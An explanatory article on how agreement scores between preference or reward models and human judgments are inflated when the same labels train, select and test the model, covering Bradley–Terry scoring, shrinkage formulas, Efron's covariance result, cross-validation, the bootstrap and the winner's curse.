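# How much agreement between preference models and people is overstated when the same data trains, selects and tests the model

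## What an agreement score measures and why it can be too high

A preference model predicts which option a person or group would choose or rate higher. AI developers use preference models to rank a chatbot's answers and to train the chatbot on that ranking. Psychologists built simpler ones decades earlier to imitate clinicians and other expert judges. To test such a model, its makers compare its outputs with human judgments and report an agreement score, such as the percentage of choices it predicts correctly. The score comes out too high if they also used the same judgments to fit the model, to pick it from many candidates, or to check it repeatedly while making changes.

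### From one judge to a reward model

The simplest preference model is a regression that predicts one judge's ratings. Suppose an admissions officer has rated 200 applicants from 1 to 10. A linear regression finds the weights on grades, test scores and years of work experience that bring its predictions closest to her ratings. The same weights can then be used to estimate how she would rate a new applicant.

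A reward model does the same job for answers written by a language model. People read a prompt and two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then take a language model and, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the answer's score $r$. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

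$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over the labelled pairs. This average keeps falling as the chosen answers pull further ahead, including in pairs where the annotator made a mistake or picked at random. Lambert notes that developers therefore usually pass over the data only once. He also reports that annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields many overlapping pairs. The reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled those pairs together as if they were unrelated.

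The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, that only score differences count, and that it makes no difference which annotator gave the label (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Real preferences often violate these assumptions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses range from stable preferences to answers with no underlying preference. An agreement score measures how well a preference model matches the labels, whether or not those labels reflect a preference.

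### Scores and their margin of error

The usual score for pairs of answers is accuracy. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the widely used benchmark RewardBench, counts a pair as a win when the reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Accuracy is the share of wins, and random scoring gets 50%.

Agreement with ratings needs other measures, such as correlation and R squared. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Spearman's version uses only their rank order. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports Spearman correlations with human ratings for one robot reward model on 1,000 test cases: 0.42 when the model rated attempts singly and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs. R squared is the share of the variation in human ratings that the predictions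 account for. It equals one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the ratings from their mean. On new cases it can fall below zero if the predictions do worse than guessing the mean every time.

Safety filters, which label text as acceptable or harmful, are usually scored with F1. Suppose people label 80 messages as harmful, and a filter flags 50 messages, including 40 of those 80. Its precision is 40/50, or 0.8, and its recall is 40/80, or 0.5. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, which here is 0.62. Another common measure, Cohen's kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance agreement.

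All of these vary with the luck of the draw. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent cases, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a proprietary reward model picked the human winner in 73.9% of 195 coding pairs. The standard error is 3.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 68% to 80%. An overstatement of five points could hide inside it. The public reward model in the same comparison scored 57.3%, and that gap is too large to blame on chance. Related cases widen the interval further: where many questions concerned the same passage of text, Miller found a standard error three times as large as the simple formula gives.

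The standard error formula assumes that the test cases had no influence on the model. Using the same labels to train or select the model breaks that assumption, and the standard error does not include the resulting bias.

### Three ways to score well on coin flips

The standard precaution is to divide the labelled cases into three sets. Developers fit the model on a training set, compare versions of it on a validation set, and measure the final choice on a test set. They don't fit the model to the validation or test sets, which are both called holdout sets. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes the approach as "anything goes on the training set", with the test set deciding the ranking.

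In an artificial example, coin tosses decide which answer is preferred in each of 1,000 pairs. A lookup table that stores all the results agrees with them 100% of the time. The table has no entries for new pairs, so it can only guess, and its guesses match new coin tosses 50% of the time on average. The other 50 points in its original score come only from fitting the stored results.

Neural networks can do much the same. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the correct labels of images with random ones and found that ordinary training still fitted them. On a million images, with labels drawn at random from 1,000 categories, the trained network reproduced 95.2% of the labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that memorised the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on images they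 have not seen.

Selection inflates a score even when the holdout labels play no part in fitting. If 100 developers each give a copy of the table a different rule for guessing on unknown pairs, and all the copies are scored on the same validation set of 100 new coin flips, every copy has a true accuracy of 50%. But the scores have a standard error of five points, so the best of the 100 will typically reach 62 or 63%. Reporting that score overstates the copy's accuracy, an error known as the winner's curse, because the copy came first by luck on those 100 flips.

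A single developer can raise the score further still through adaptive reuse, which means checking models against the same holdout set repeatedly and using each score to decide what to change next. She changes her guess on one validation pair, then keeps the change if the score rises and reverses it if the score falls. After 100 rounds, her table of guesses scores 100% on the validation set, although she has never seen a label. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that, in general, once a team changes its model in response to a holdout score, the model and the holdout data are no longer independent, and the usual guarantee no longer holds.

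In all of these examples, the model would score about 50% on an untouched test set, which is the correct score. A test set is no longer reliable if its cases, or close copies of them, end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Human preferences are far more predictable than coin flips, so the inflation in practice should be smaller than in these examples.

### Optimism and distribution shift

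A model often does worse in use than its reported score promised, and reuse of labels is only one possible cause. Write $A_{\text{reported}}$ for the published score, $A_{\text{same}}$ for the score the same model would get on an unlimited supply of new cases from the same source, and $A_{\text{use}}$ for its score on the cases it meets in use. Then

$$A_{\text{reported}} - A_{\text{use}} = (A_{\text{reported}} - A_{\text{same}}) + (A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{use}})$$

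The expected value of the first bracket is the optimism. The second bracket is the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the test cases and the cases in use. Suppose a reward model scores 80% on the developers' validation pairs, would score 74% on new pairs from the same annotators and prompts, and scores 68% on the questions that customers send. Of the 12 points lost, six are optimism and six are distribution shift. Distribution shift can also raise the score, if customers send easier questions.

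In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) split the difference between scores on an old test set and a newly collected one in nearly the same way, but add a third term for the new set's sampling error. They point out that two scores from a single model cannot separate the first two terms. They therefore compared many models from different years, since later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test.

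Optimism and distribution shift need different remedies. Optimism is an error in measuring the model, so correcting it doesn't change the model itself. Fresh labels from the original source remove the error, a statistical correction may estimate it, and a test set that developers open only once prevents it. None of these remedies helps against distribution shift. If the developers in the example buy 10,000 more labels from the original annotators, they will measure the model's 74% score very precisely, but its score for customers will still be 68%. To measure the shift, they need labels on customers' questions, and to reduce it, they probably also have to train on such questions.

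### The limit that human disagreement sets

No model can agree with everyone when people disagree among themselves. Lambert and colleagues state that this disagreement caps accuracy at 60 to 70% on older preference test sets, such as Anthropic's on helpful and harmless answers and OpenAI's on summaries. Their source, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among the labellers who produced OpenAI's training data.

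These figures describe agreement between two people, and a model can exceed them without its score being inflated. If 80% of annotators favour one answer in every pair, two random annotators agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%. A model that always outputs the more popular answer agrees with a random annotator 80% of the time, because it adds no noise of its own. The size of this gain depends on how disagreement is distributed across pairs. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the model gains nothing. In general, for annotators from one pool who agree with each other at rate $a$, the best attainable accuracy against a single annotator lies between $a$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\sqrt{2a-1})$. For OpenAI's 72.6%, that range is about 73% to 84%. *TripScore* (2025), a travel-planning benchmark with three possible verdicts, uses the upper end of such a range,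 converting human agreement of 71.7% into a ceiling of 83.9%.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) confirmed the effect by simulation. Two artificial annotators labelled cases at random, with probabilities set by the same logistic curve. A logistic regression fitted to 1,000 of their labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against them on new cases, compared with 0.58 between the annotators themselves. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a real case, in which an automatic judge of 168 images reached a kappa of 0.729 with the majority of four human annotators, higher than the kappa between any two of the humans. Part of that gap comes from the majority vote, which averages out individual noise and so raises the attainable score.

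Treating raw agreement as the ceiling can therefore mislead in both directions. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) takes experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound, and concludes from its model's 65.7% on held-out pairs that ambiguous cases explain most of the remaining error. The true ceiling could be above 80%, in which case a good deal of the error would come from the model instead. On RewardBench, the best scores on the older test sets were 75.7% for Anthropic's helpfulness data, 76.7% for OpenAI's summaries and 80.9% for the Stanford Human Preferences data, all above the supposed limit of 70%. Some high-scoring models had trained on the training portions of these datasets, as Lambert and colleagues note, but others had not, so the scores are a reason to suspect leakage but do not prove it.

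A score above a properly calculated ceiling is a stronger warning. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphics. The panel was unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%. A model that was always right on the unanimous and four-to-one pairs, and right half the time on the three-to-two pairs, would match the majority 76.7% of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that any accuracy above 78% on these data very likely means leaked validation data or misaligned labels. Their threshold may be a little strict, since their own small model scored 60% on the three-to-two pairs. If that figure holds on new pairs, a model that matched it and got every other pair right would score 81%. Their model scored 61% overall, so a reported score of 85% would need an explanation.

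### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Comparing a score with a ceiling reveals only the largest overstatements. A model with a true accuracy of 65% and a reported accuracy of 72% would still fall below most ceilings, so detecting that seven-point overstatement requires other methods.

Theory gives the expected optimism exactly for simple models and an upper limit for more complicated ones, though a limit that holds in the worst case may be far above what happens in practice. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true preferences and can therefore compute the optimism directly, but the result applies to people only as far as the artificial judges resemble them. Experiments with held-back human labels avoid this problem because they use real preferences. They measure how much agreement drops from fitted cases to new ones, and distribution shift does not affect the result because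 both sets of cases come from the same source.

The effect of a whole research field adaptively reusing a test set for years is harder to reproduce in an experiment. Rebuilt test sets can reveal it, but they also introduce some distribution shift, since nobody can repeat the original collection exactly. Competitions with a second, hidden test set offer a related check, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred of them. Audits examine how a particular published score was produced, for example whether test cases were in the training data or how many versions a company tried before it published one. They can show that a score could have been inflated, but they often don't measure by how much.

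## Theory: how fitting a model inflates its agreement with the data

### Shrinkage in educational and personnel testing

In the early 1930s, psychologists who designed tests for schools and employers noticed that their regression equations predicted less accurately for new people than for the people used to fit them. An equation might combine several test scores to predict a pupil's grades. The psychologists judged it by the multiple correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and actual grades. The square of that correlation is R squared.

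Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traces the early work. In 1931 Larson randomly divided an educational sample, fitted an equation to one part and tested it on the other to measure what he called the "shrinkage" of the multiple correlation. Stone calls the conclusions Larson drew from the size of the drop "statistically reckless", and they led Wherry to publish a formula that same year that corrects R squared without a second sample. In 1941 Horst, who tried to predict success in marriage, compared an original sample with a "check" sample and found that the drop depended strongly on how he had constructed the predictor.

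At a 1951 symposium on cross-validation, Mosier proposed splitting the sample in half, fitting an equation to each half and testing it on the other. The researcher then fits a final equation to everyone and estimates its accuracy by averaging the two test scores. This estimate is pessimistic because equations fitted to half the people predict less accurately. Drasgow, Dorans and Tucker, in *Estimators of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, simulated the method with 12 predictors and 60 people. Equations fitted to all 60 had an average squared correlation of 0.353 with outcomes in the population, but Mosier's method gave an average estimate of 0.260.

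Leaving out one person at a time nearly removes this problem. UCL Department of Statistical Science's *A little more than half a century ago* (2024) credits Stone's paper with first defining the procedure, though Stone credits Lachenbruch, who had followed a suggestion by Mosteller and Wallace. Stone's contribution was to use the left-out cases to choose a predictor as well as to assess it. He pointed out that assessing a predictor chosen this way requires a second layer of left-out cases. Developers skip this layer when they tune a model on its cross-validation score and then report that score.

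### The best possible equation and the fitted equation

Suppose a researcher models one judge, as the psychologist Lewis Goldberg did with clinicians. The judge rates 50 cases, each described by 10 cues, and a linear regression on the cues reaches an R squared of 0.50. The researcher might want to know how well the best possible linear equation, fitted to unlimited ratings, would predict the judge, or how well her own equation, fitted to 50 ratings, will predict the judge's next ratings.

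Herzberg (1969), in *The Parameters of Cross-Validation*, distinguishes the population multiple correlation, $\rho$, which the best possible equation achieves, from the population cross-validity, $\rho_c$, which the fitted equation achieves in the whole population. $\rho_c$ is lower than $\rho$ because the estimated weights are not the best ones, and the correlation in the sample is, on average, higher than $\rho$. An agreement score for a preference model should estimate $\rho_c$, because users get the fitted model and not the ideal one.

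The familiar adjusted R squared estimates $\rho^2$. For $n$ ratings and $m$ cues it is

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - \frac{n-1}{n-m-1}\,(1-R^2)$$

With 50 ratings, 10 cues and an R squared of 0.50, the formula gives 0.37. Statistics packages often attribute it to Wherry, though Herzberg notes that Wherry's original had $n-m$ in the denominator. Larson and Wherry both compared their estimates with results in second samples, which measure $\rho_c$, so the two quantities have been confused since the formula was introduced. Kennedy, in *Estimation of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, found that researchers still commonly used the formula to estimate performance on new cases.

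A formula that usually carries the names of Stein and Darlington corrects for the estimated weights as well:

$$R^2_{\text{SD}} = 1 - \frac{n-1}{n-m-1}\cdot\frac{n-2}{n-m-2}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n}\,(1-R^2)$$

For the same judge, it gives 0.19, which is less than half of the original 0.50. The adjusted R squared accounts for less than half of this drop.

Browne derived a different formula in 1975, which starts from $\rho^2$:

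$$\rho_c^2 = \frac{(n-m-3)\,\rho^4+\rho^2}{(n-2m-2)\,\rho^2+m}$$

Putting in the adjusted value of 0.37 for $\rho^2$ gives about 0.27. Drasgow and colleagues compared the formulas in 48 simulated conditions, with 4 to 12 predictors and 30 to 240 people, and found Browne's nearly unbiased. The Stein–Darlington formula gave estimates that were too low, most of all in small samples with weak relationships. They traced this to the formula's assumption that predictions are uncorrelated with their errors in the population.

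The estimates of 0.19 and 0.27 differ partly because they use different definitions of R squared. Overfitted weights usually spread the predictions too widely around their mean. This excess spread does not affect a correlation, so Browne's 0.27 estimates how well the equation will order new cases. It does increase the squared errors, on which the Stein–Darlington formula is based. That formula's 0.19 is the better estimate if R squared means one minus the error ratio and the researcher intends to use the predicted ratings without adjustment.

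Browne's formula is also easy to misuse. If the researcher enters the raw 0.50 instead of the adjusted 0.37, she gets 0.41, which is higher than the estimate for the best possible equation. Walker (2007), in *Estimation Methods for Cross-Validation Prediction Accuracy*, entered raw values for nine textbook datasets and counted the whole drop from R squared as bias. Browne's formula scored as the most accurate in eight of them, but that scoring favors formulas that correct very little.

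All of these formulas assume a least-squares regression whose cues the researcher chose in advance. Kennedy simulated selecting the best five, six or seven of nine cues with the same data used to fit the regression. The Stein–Darlington formula was then the most accurate in 12 of 18 conditions, and Browne's never beat it. This is probably because the Stein–Darlington formula's excessive correction offset some of the inflation from selecting cues, which none of the formulas accounts for.

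### Efron's covariance formula

The formulas above apply only to linear regression. Bradley Efron found a more general expression for optimism, which University of Michigan's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning* derives in a few lines. Let $y_i$ be the judge's rating of case $i$. It is the sum of $\mu_i$, the average she would give if she rated the case many times, and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat y_i$ be the model's prediction after fitting, and let $y_i'$ be a fresh rating of the same case, with the same average and new noise. For each case, the squared error against the fresh rating exceeds the squared error against the old one by

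$$(y_i'-\hat y_i)^2-(y_i-\hat y_i)^2 = (y_i'^2-y_i^2)+2\hat y_i\,(y_i-y_i')$$

The first bracket averages zero, because old and fresh ratings have the same distribution. In the remaining term, the fresh rating had no influence on the prediction, so the average of $\hat y_i y_i'$ is just $\mu_i$ times the average prediction. Subtracting that from the average of $\hat y_i y_i$ leaves the covariance between the prediction and the label that helped to produce it. Averaged over all $n$ cases, the optimism is

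$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{cov}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

The covariance is large when changing a case's label moves the model's prediction for that case in the same direction. A model that ignores the labels has zero optimism. The derivation does not depend on the form of the model, so the result holds for a regression, a decision tree or a neural network.

In linear regression each prediction is a weighted sum of all the labels, $\hat y_i=\sum_j h_{ij}y_j$, and the weights $h_{ij}$ depend only on the cues. Noise in different labels is unrelated, so only the case's own label contributes to the covariance, which is $h_{ii}\sigma^2$. The $h_{ii}$ always add up to $p$, the number of fitted coefficients including the constant. The optimism is therefore

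$$\frac{2p\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the linear equation is right, half of the gap between the training error and the error on fresh ratings arises because the coefficients were fitted partly to noise, which makes the training error too low by $p\sigma^2/n$. The other half is real extra error on fresh ratings, because fitting the noise also made the coefficients less accurate.

If we scale the judge's 50 ratings so that their average squared deviation from the mean is 1, the average squared error in the sample is 0.50. With 11 coefficients, the usual estimate of $\sigma^2$ is $25/39$, or 0.64, and the optimism is $2\times 11\times 0.64/50$, or 0.28. The estimated error on fresh ratings of the same cases is therefore 0.78, which corresponds to an R squared of 0.23. An older formula that Herzberg attributes to Lord and Nicholson, who treated the cues as fixed, gives exactly the same value.

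The Stein–Darlington value is lower, at 0.19, because it allows for new cases with new combinations of cues. Some of these are further from the original cases, where errors in the weights make predictions less accurate. In *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), Efron cites a result by Rosset and Tibshirani that the factor 2 in $2p\sigma^2/n$ becomes $2+(p+1)/(n-p-1)$ in this situation if the cues are normally distributed. For the judge, this factor is about 2.3, which accounts for the remaining difference.

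### Accuracy on preference pairs

The same covariance formula gives the optimism of an accuracy score. If a label $y$ is 1 when the annotator preferred answer A and 0 when she preferred B, and the model's prediction $\hat y$ is coded the same way, then $y+\hat y-2y\hat y$ is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. When we subtract the error on the old labels from the error on fresh ones, the $y$ and $\hat y$ terms cancel on average and only the product term remains, so accuracy is again overstated by $2/n$ times the sum of the covariances between labels and predictions.

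For a pair in which a fraction $\pi$ of annotators prefer A, the covariance between the training label and the model's prediction is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the effect of the label on the prediction. That effect is the probability that the model picks A when the training label was A, minus the probability that it picks A when the label was B. If 70% of annotators prefer one of the two answers in every pair, and the effect is always 0.1, training accuracy is too high by twice the covariance, which is $2\times 0.7\times 0.3\times 0.1$, or 4.2 percentage points.

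*How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) illustrates how overstatement depends on the ratio of cases to coefficients. In one example, a logistic regression used distance to predict whether a football player's kicks would succeed. Fitted to 100 kicks, it classified 69% of them correctly, which overstated its accuracy by an estimated 1.2 points. Fitted to a random 20 of those kicks, it classified 60% correctly, an estimated overstatement of 6.6 points. In a separate simulation with 20 cases and three coefficients, accuracy averaged 74.6% on the fitted cases and 65.8% on new outcomes.

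A simple approximation gives the optimism in log loss, the quantity that reward models minimise in fitting. Suppose developers freeze a language model and fit only a linear layer with $p$ weights on top of its internal features, using $n$ pairs of answers. The Bradley–Terry probability depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, so this is a logistic regression on the differences between their features. Efron showed that the optimism of such a model's deviance, which is twice the log loss, is about $2p/n$, so the log loss on the training data is too low by about $p/n$. With 4,096 weights and 50,000 pairs that is 0.08, compared with a log loss of 0.69 for guessing at 50%. The same reasoning leads to Akaike's information criterion, a standard penalty for comparing models of different sizes, and *Cross-Validation Methods* (2000) points out that the criterion is equivalent to a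 form of cross-validation.

The approximation is less reliable when there are few cases. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* fitted a logistic regression with 17 coefficients to 200 simulated patients. Under the approximation, the covariances should have added up to about 17, but estimates of their sum averaged 23, so the simple penalty was about a quarter too small.

### Many features and memorised labels

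Logistic regression also exaggerates its coefficients when the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases. The statisticians Pragya Sur and Emmanuel Candès worked out this bias in 2019 for data with normally distributed features. In their setting, the bias remains even with thousands of cases, although standard theory treats the estimates as centred on the true values.

Inflated coefficients make a preference model overconfident. Suppose the true difference between two answers' scores is 1, so 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring one. If fitting inflates every coefficient by half, the difference becomes 1.5 and the model predicts 82%. Its accuracy does not change, because multiplying all score differences by the same positive number never reverses a choice. A developer who checks only accuracy would therefore miss the overconfidence, which log loss on new pairs would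 reveal.

With still more features, a linear layer can rank the preferred answer first in every training pair. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear rule with $p$ weights has a 50% chance of fitting $2p$ cases without error when the labels are random and the features are in general position. A layer with 4,096 weights could therefore fit about 8,000 random preferences. Once the layer ranks every pair correctly, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the log loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

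Large neural networks can reproduce far more labels than that, including random ones. For them, the number of parameters is a poor guide to optimism, but the covariance formula still applies. If a network reproduces every label, its prediction equals the label, so the covariance is the label's variance. Regardless of its number of parameters, its optimism in squared error is then $2\sigma^2$, the same as for linear regression with as many coefficients as cases.

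For accuracy, the corresponding optimism is the average of $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which is also the probability that two random annotators disagree. A network that has memorised one label per pair agrees with a second annotator on those pairs as often as the first annotator would. If annotators agree 72.6% of the time, as OpenAI's labellers did, the network's training accuracy of 100% would be 27.4 points too high. For the lookup table of coin tosses, the formula gives 50 points. On new pairs, the network's accuracy could be higher or lower than 72.6%, depending on what it has learned beyond the stored labels.

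Reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data, which limits how far each label can shift the model's prediction for its own pair. In principle, an analyst can measure the remaining effect directly by generating artificial labels from the fitted model, refitting the model to them, and repeating this several hundred times to see how each prediction moves with its label. This takes seconds for a small regression but would require several hundred training runs for a large reward model. Testing on labels not used in fitting takes much less computation.

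### Cross-validation step by step

Cross-validation uses a single dataset to test a model on pairs it was not fitted to. In the five-fold version, the analyst divides 1,000 labelled pairs into five folds of 200. She fits the model to four folds, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. The average of the five scores is the estimate of agreement. She then usually fits a sixth model to all 1,000 pairs for actual use.

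Cross-validation works because a label in the test fold has no influence on the prediction for its own pair. This makes the covariance in Efron's formula zero if the cases are independent. Cross-validation also requires every step that uses the labels to be repeated in each round, using only the training folds. If the analyst picks the ten most predictive cues from all 1,000 pairs before forming the folds, the test labels have already influenced the model.

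In linear regression, leaving out one case at a time doesn't require refitting the model. Dividing each case's ordinary error by $1-h_{ii}$ gives the error the model would have made on that case if it had been fitted without it. Efron describes a shortcut called generalized cross-validation, which replaces each $h_{ii}$ with the average, $p/n$. For the judge with 50 ratings, it raises the average squared error from 0.50 to $0.50/0.78^2$, or 0.82, and lowers R squared to 0.19. The Stein–Darlington formula gave the same result through different algebra.

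A cross-validated score slightly understates a model's accuracy on average, because each round fits the model to fewer cases than the final model uses. The bigger problem is that the score is noisy. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* fits a curve with five coefficients to 20 points. The squared error on those points was 1.99 and the true error was 2.40, but leave-one-out cross-validation estimated it at 3.59. A single point accounted for 40% of that estimate.

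In the same article's simulation of 200 patients, the cross-validated error averaged 1.16 over 100 simulated datasets and the true error averaged 1.07, a reasonable match. But in datasets where the fitted model was worse than average, its cross-validated error tended to be lower. Cross-validation estimates how well the fitting procedure does on average over datasets of this kind, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular dataset produced a lucky or an unlucky model. The spread of scores within a single dataset is also an unreliable guide to the uncertainty, because the folds share most of their training data. *Cross-validation* (2021) gives an example in which the usual confidence intervals are too narrow.

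### The bootstrap correction

The bootstrap takes another route, by imitating the whole process of drawing a sample and overfitting it. To correct an accuracy score, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the model to all $n$ cases and record its accuracy on them.
2. Draw $n$ cases at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
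3. Fit the model to this new sample, score it on the new sample and on the original dataset, and subtract the second score from the first.
4. Repeat the draw and the fit a few hundred times, average the differences, and subtract that average from the accuracy in step 1.

The average difference estimates the optimism, assuming that a bootstrap sample relates to the original dataset as the dataset relates to the population. This assumption is roughly true for a regression with many cases per coefficient, but badly wrong for a model that memorises, because the original dataset contains the cases the model has just memorised.

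The bootstrap correction can badly underestimate optimism, as the lookup table for coin tosses shows. A bootstrap sample includes about 63.2% of the original cases. A table fitted to that sample scores 100% on it and 81.6% on the original dataset, where it gets all of the included cases right and half of the others. The estimated optimism is therefore 18.4 points. Subtracting this from the original table's score of 100% gives a "corrected" accuracy of 81.6%, but its true accuracy is 50%.

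One remedy is to score each bootstrap model only on the cases that its sample left out. For ordinary models, this tends to overestimate the error, because each bootstrap model is fitted to fewer distinct cases. Efron's .632 rule offsets this by adding 0.632 times the error on left-out cases to 0.368 times the error on fitted cases. The rule still fails for the lookup table, because it would estimate the error as 0.632 times 50%, which gives an accuracy of 68% instead of 50%. Efron and Tibshirani later devised a version called .632+ to reduce the bias for such overfitted models.

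For models that don't memorise, the bootstrap's advantage is lower noise. In simulations by Efron and Tibshirani (1997), the gain over cross-validation was roughly what a 60% larger training set would bring. The methods rank similarly on the 200 simulated patients. Total prediction error averaged about 214, and estimates of it were typically off by 54 with no correction, 49 with cross-validation, 41 with the .632 rule and 35 with the covariance formula. Cross-validation removed most of the bias but added so much noise that a single estimate was hardly closer to the true value than the uncorrected one. The covariance formula had an advantage, however, because the simulated outcomes came from the same kind of model that it assumes.

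### Shrinkage estimates

Shrinkage pulls noisy estimates toward a common value, so it changes the model itself and not just its reported score. In a simple version from Stone's paper, for groups of equal size, the prediction for each group is a weighted average of its own average and the overall average, and cross-validation chooses the weights. When Stone applied it to baseball players' first 45 at-bats, the overall average received a weight of 0.877. With an overall average of 27%, a player who had hit 40% of the time would get a prediction of about 29%.

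The same approach could score chatbots that have each received only 45 human votes. It assumes the groups are similar enough for the overall average to be informative about each one. The predictions improve on average, but the shrunken prediction for a truly exceptional player will be too low.

Ridge regression applies shrinkage to coefficients. It adds a penalty of $\gamma$ times the sum of their squares to the squared error, which pulls them toward zero. The summed covariance falls from $p\sigma^2$ to

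$$\sigma^2\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{e_j}{e_j+\gamma}$$

where the $e_j$ measure how much the cues vary in each independent direction. Directions with little variation, where the data say least about the weights, shrink the most.

However, lower optimism does not guarantee a better model. Suppose that the 10 cues for the judge with 50 ratings are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the constant is unpenalised. A penalty that halves every weight cuts the optimism from 0.28 to 0.15. But the best equation in the population would explain a variance of about 0.38, and halving its weights loses a quarter of that, or 0.095. This loss almost exactly cancels the gain from less noisy weights, so the model's error on fresh ratings hardly changes. Keeping three quarters of each weight would be close to ideal, and would reduce the error caused by imperfect weights from 0.13 to 0.10. The researcher does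 not know the ideal penalty, and if she picks it by its score on some labels, she needs other labels to test the result.

### Why related pairs belong in one fold

Preference data often violate the independence that these methods need. When an annotator ranks nine answers to one prompt, as some did for InstructGPT, the ranking yields 36 pairs. Suppose she ranks them at random, so that no model can do better than 50% on new prompts. An analyst leaves out one pair at a time and fits a model flexible enough to memorize the other 35. If A beat B and B beat C, the model can infer that A beat C. It has to guess only on the eight pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. Its cross-validated accuracy would be 89% (28 correct inferences plus half of the eight guesses, out of 36). With four answers per prompt, it would still be 75%.

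In terms of Efron's derivation, the left-out label is no longer independent of the prediction, because it and its neighbours together determined the labels used to fit the model. Assigning whole prompts to folds fixes this. All 36 pairs from a prompt are then used together, either for fitting or for testing, and the accuracy in the example returns to 50%.

Neighbouring months or years in weather records also resemble each other. Mielke, Berry and colleagues (1997), in *A Single-Sample Estimate of Shrinkage in Meteorological Forecasting*, warn that testing a model on one left-out case at a time may therefore overestimate its performance on new data. They advise leaving out a block longer than the cycle in the data.

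Annotators create a similar link between pairs. If half of them always prefer the longer answer and the other half always prefer the shorter one, a model that can identify an annotator, perhaps by the style of her prompts, learns her preference from some of her pairs and predicts the rest perfectly. For a new annotator, its predictions are no better than chance. Cross-validation reveals this difference when each annotator's pairs are kept in the same fold. This grouping is unnecessary only if the model will serve the same annotators whose labels trained it.

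Many annotators often label the same prompts, so no division into folds can keep each prompt's pairs together and also keep each annotator's pairs together. The analyst can instead divide the prompts and the annotators into five groups each, test on the pairs that one group of annotators labeled from one group of prompts, and train only on pairs that involve neither group. If the labels are spread evenly, each round trains on 64% of the pairs, tests on 4% and discards the remaining 32%. The bootstrap should likewise draw whole prompts or annotators instead of single pairs.

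## Theory: how picking the best of many candidates inflates its score

If a developer scores 20 reward models on the same held-out pairs and reports the highest score, that score will still be too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse. This happens even though each model's score is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the model's true accuracy over many possible test sets.

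### Why the highest score is biased

Suppose that two reward models are each truly 70% accurate, and that chance in the choice of test examples moves each score up or down by two points, independently and with equal probability. Both models score 72% a quarter of the time, both score 68% a quarter of the time, and one scores 72% and the other 68% the remaining half. The higher score is therefore 72% three times out of four and 68% otherwise, which averages 71%. This is one point above either model's true accuracy, because picking the winner keeps the higher score whenever the two differ.

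The higher of two scores is their mean plus half the gap between them. The mean is unbiased, so the overstatement is half the average gap. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard error of 1, the gap has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ and an average size of $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.13. The overstatement is therefore about 0.56 standard errors.

For $K$ equally good candidates with independent errors, the expected highest error is

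$$E_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the density of a standard normal error at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that an error falls below $x$. Any of the $K$ candidates can have the error $x$, and the other $K-1$ must then fall below it. Multiplying $E_K$ by the standard error of one score gives the overstatement.

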